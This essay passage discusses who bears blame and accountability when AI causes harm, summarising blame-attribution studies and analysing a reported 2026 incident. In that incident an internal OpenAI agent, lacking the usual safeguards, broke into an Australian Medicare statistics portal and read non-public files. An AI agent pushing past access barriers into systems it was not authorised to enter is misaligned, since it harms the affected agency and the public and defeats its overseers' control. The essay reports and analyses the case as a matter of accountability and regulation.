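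Minjoo Joo (2024), in "It's the AI's fault, not mine", asked people about wrongs based on real cases involving artificial intelligence. Across three studies, participants blamed a system more when they thought it had a more humanlike mind. In those cases they also blamed the company less, but only if they had to divide the blame between the parties rather than rate each one separately. The apparent shielding of the company may therefore come partly from asking people to divide a fixed total, since blaming one party more need not mean blaming another less, as with the three men and the car.

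Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha (2023), in "Blaming Humans and Machines", ran three studies with 1,153 participants, who judged a system, its designers and its users. Participants blamed the designers and users more when they thought the system's decisions were unfair or harmful, but this had little or no effect on how much they blamed the system. Their blame for the system depended mainly on whether they thought blaming a machine was a suitable response. Whether the system could explain its decisions made no difference to how much they blamed any of the three.

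In 2021, Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart told 347 people about a system that risked poisoning others by using a new fertiliser, and varied how sophisticated the system was. Participants were more willing to say that a sophisticated system knew of the risk, and those who said so blamed it more. The results also suggested that blame moved from the user to the system as the system became more sophisticated.

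Lima and other colleagues tested something close to Danaher's prediction in the same year, in two studies with 3,559 participants. People wanted to punish automated agents that had caused harm, although they did not think the agents had the mental states that punishment normally requires. They also did not believe the punishment would deter anyone or achieve retribution, and they were unwilling to give machines the assets or physical independence that would make punishment possible. This supports Danaher's claim that people look for someone to punish even when they recognise the target is unsuitable.

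People sometimes shift blame away from the machine. In "Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes", Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues (2020) gave participants cases in which a person and a machine shared control of a car and a pedestrian died. If only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. If both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less, as Elish's crumple zone would predict.

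Bertram Malle and colleagues (2015) gave people a version of the trolley problem in which a repairman or a repair robot could divert a runaway train, which was carrying four miners, towards a single miner. Participants more strongly expected the robot than the man to divert the train, and they blamed the robot more for not doing so. Many people therefore seem to share part of Talbot, Jenkins and Purves's conclusion, but not their reason for it, since they blame the robot for failing to act.

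All these studies except the die-rolling experiments asked people to judge descriptions of events. The participants had not been harmed and, unlike a company explaining itself to a parliament, had nothing to gain by blaming one party instead of another.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in parliament, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After trying and failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the agency in charge that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test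 file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed an address for public tip-offs at the agency, Services Australia, where staff first saw the message about 36 hours later. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office and other central bodies learned of the breach nine days after the email.

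On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. He said the company should have handled its responsibilities better, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Sam Altman, who heads the company, had declined to appear.

In Dignum's terms, the agent was responsible for the breach and Kwon was accountable for it. Unlike the agent, Kwon could explain the company's decisions to the people of Australia, apologise for them and promise changes. He could do this without having personally caused the breach, and his apology did not imply that he deserved punishment.

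Much of what Kwon had to explain involved no responsibility gap, because people at OpenAI had decided when and how to report the breach. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. He also agreed that the breach might not have come to light without OpenAI's email. He added that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and contacted their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

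The breach itself is closer to Matthias's problem. OpenAI said its models had done things it did not foresee, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026), a Ukrainian news report based on Reuters. In the same report, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, describes an agent that met clear obstacles and would not take no for an answer. One might describe a burglar the same way, and the experiments suggest that such descriptions could lead people to blame the agent more.

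Under the formal definitions, all three parties can be passively responsible for violating the value "nobody opens non-public files". The agent is responsible because it could have stopped at the first obstacle. OpenAI is also responsible if it could have kept the agent away from the portal, as is Services Australia if it could have fixed the flaw in time. To distinguish between them, one has to ask what each could reasonably have been expected to do.

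OpenAI could have known that an agent without the usual safeguards might do something harmful on the internet, even without predicting this particular breach. Kwon told the hearing that the company now monitors models in real time during training and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet improperly. KBC reports that this let OpenAI alert the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. Such monitoring was evidently feasible by October, but whether OpenAI should have had it in June depends on what the company already knew about its agents' behaviour.

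Some Australian experts called for the prosecution of OpenAI rather than its agent, so in this case the agent's involvement did not protect the company from calls for punishment. But the Australian Federal Police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun a criminal investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

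On 10 November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. It also accepted 18 recommendations from a review by its own agencies. One suggestion was a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

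This offence would not require a court to find that the model had intentions or deserved blame. It resembles passive responsibility because it concerns what the company could have prevented, but it adds a standard of reasonable care that the formal definitions lack. British law already has a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent bribery, but in those cases the person who pays the bribe is usually a criminal too. When a model does the harm, there may be no human offender, so legislators would have to define "harmful conduct" without relying on anyone's guilty mind.

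The offence would only partly address Danaher's gap. A company that carelessly released an agent could deserve its punishment, but one that had taken reasonable precautions would be innocent, however much harm the agent did and however angry its victims were.

None of this is law yet. The accepted recommendations call for officials to consider rules for reporting incidents, but they create no new duty and set no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government plans to introduce its national AI standards to parliament in 2027.
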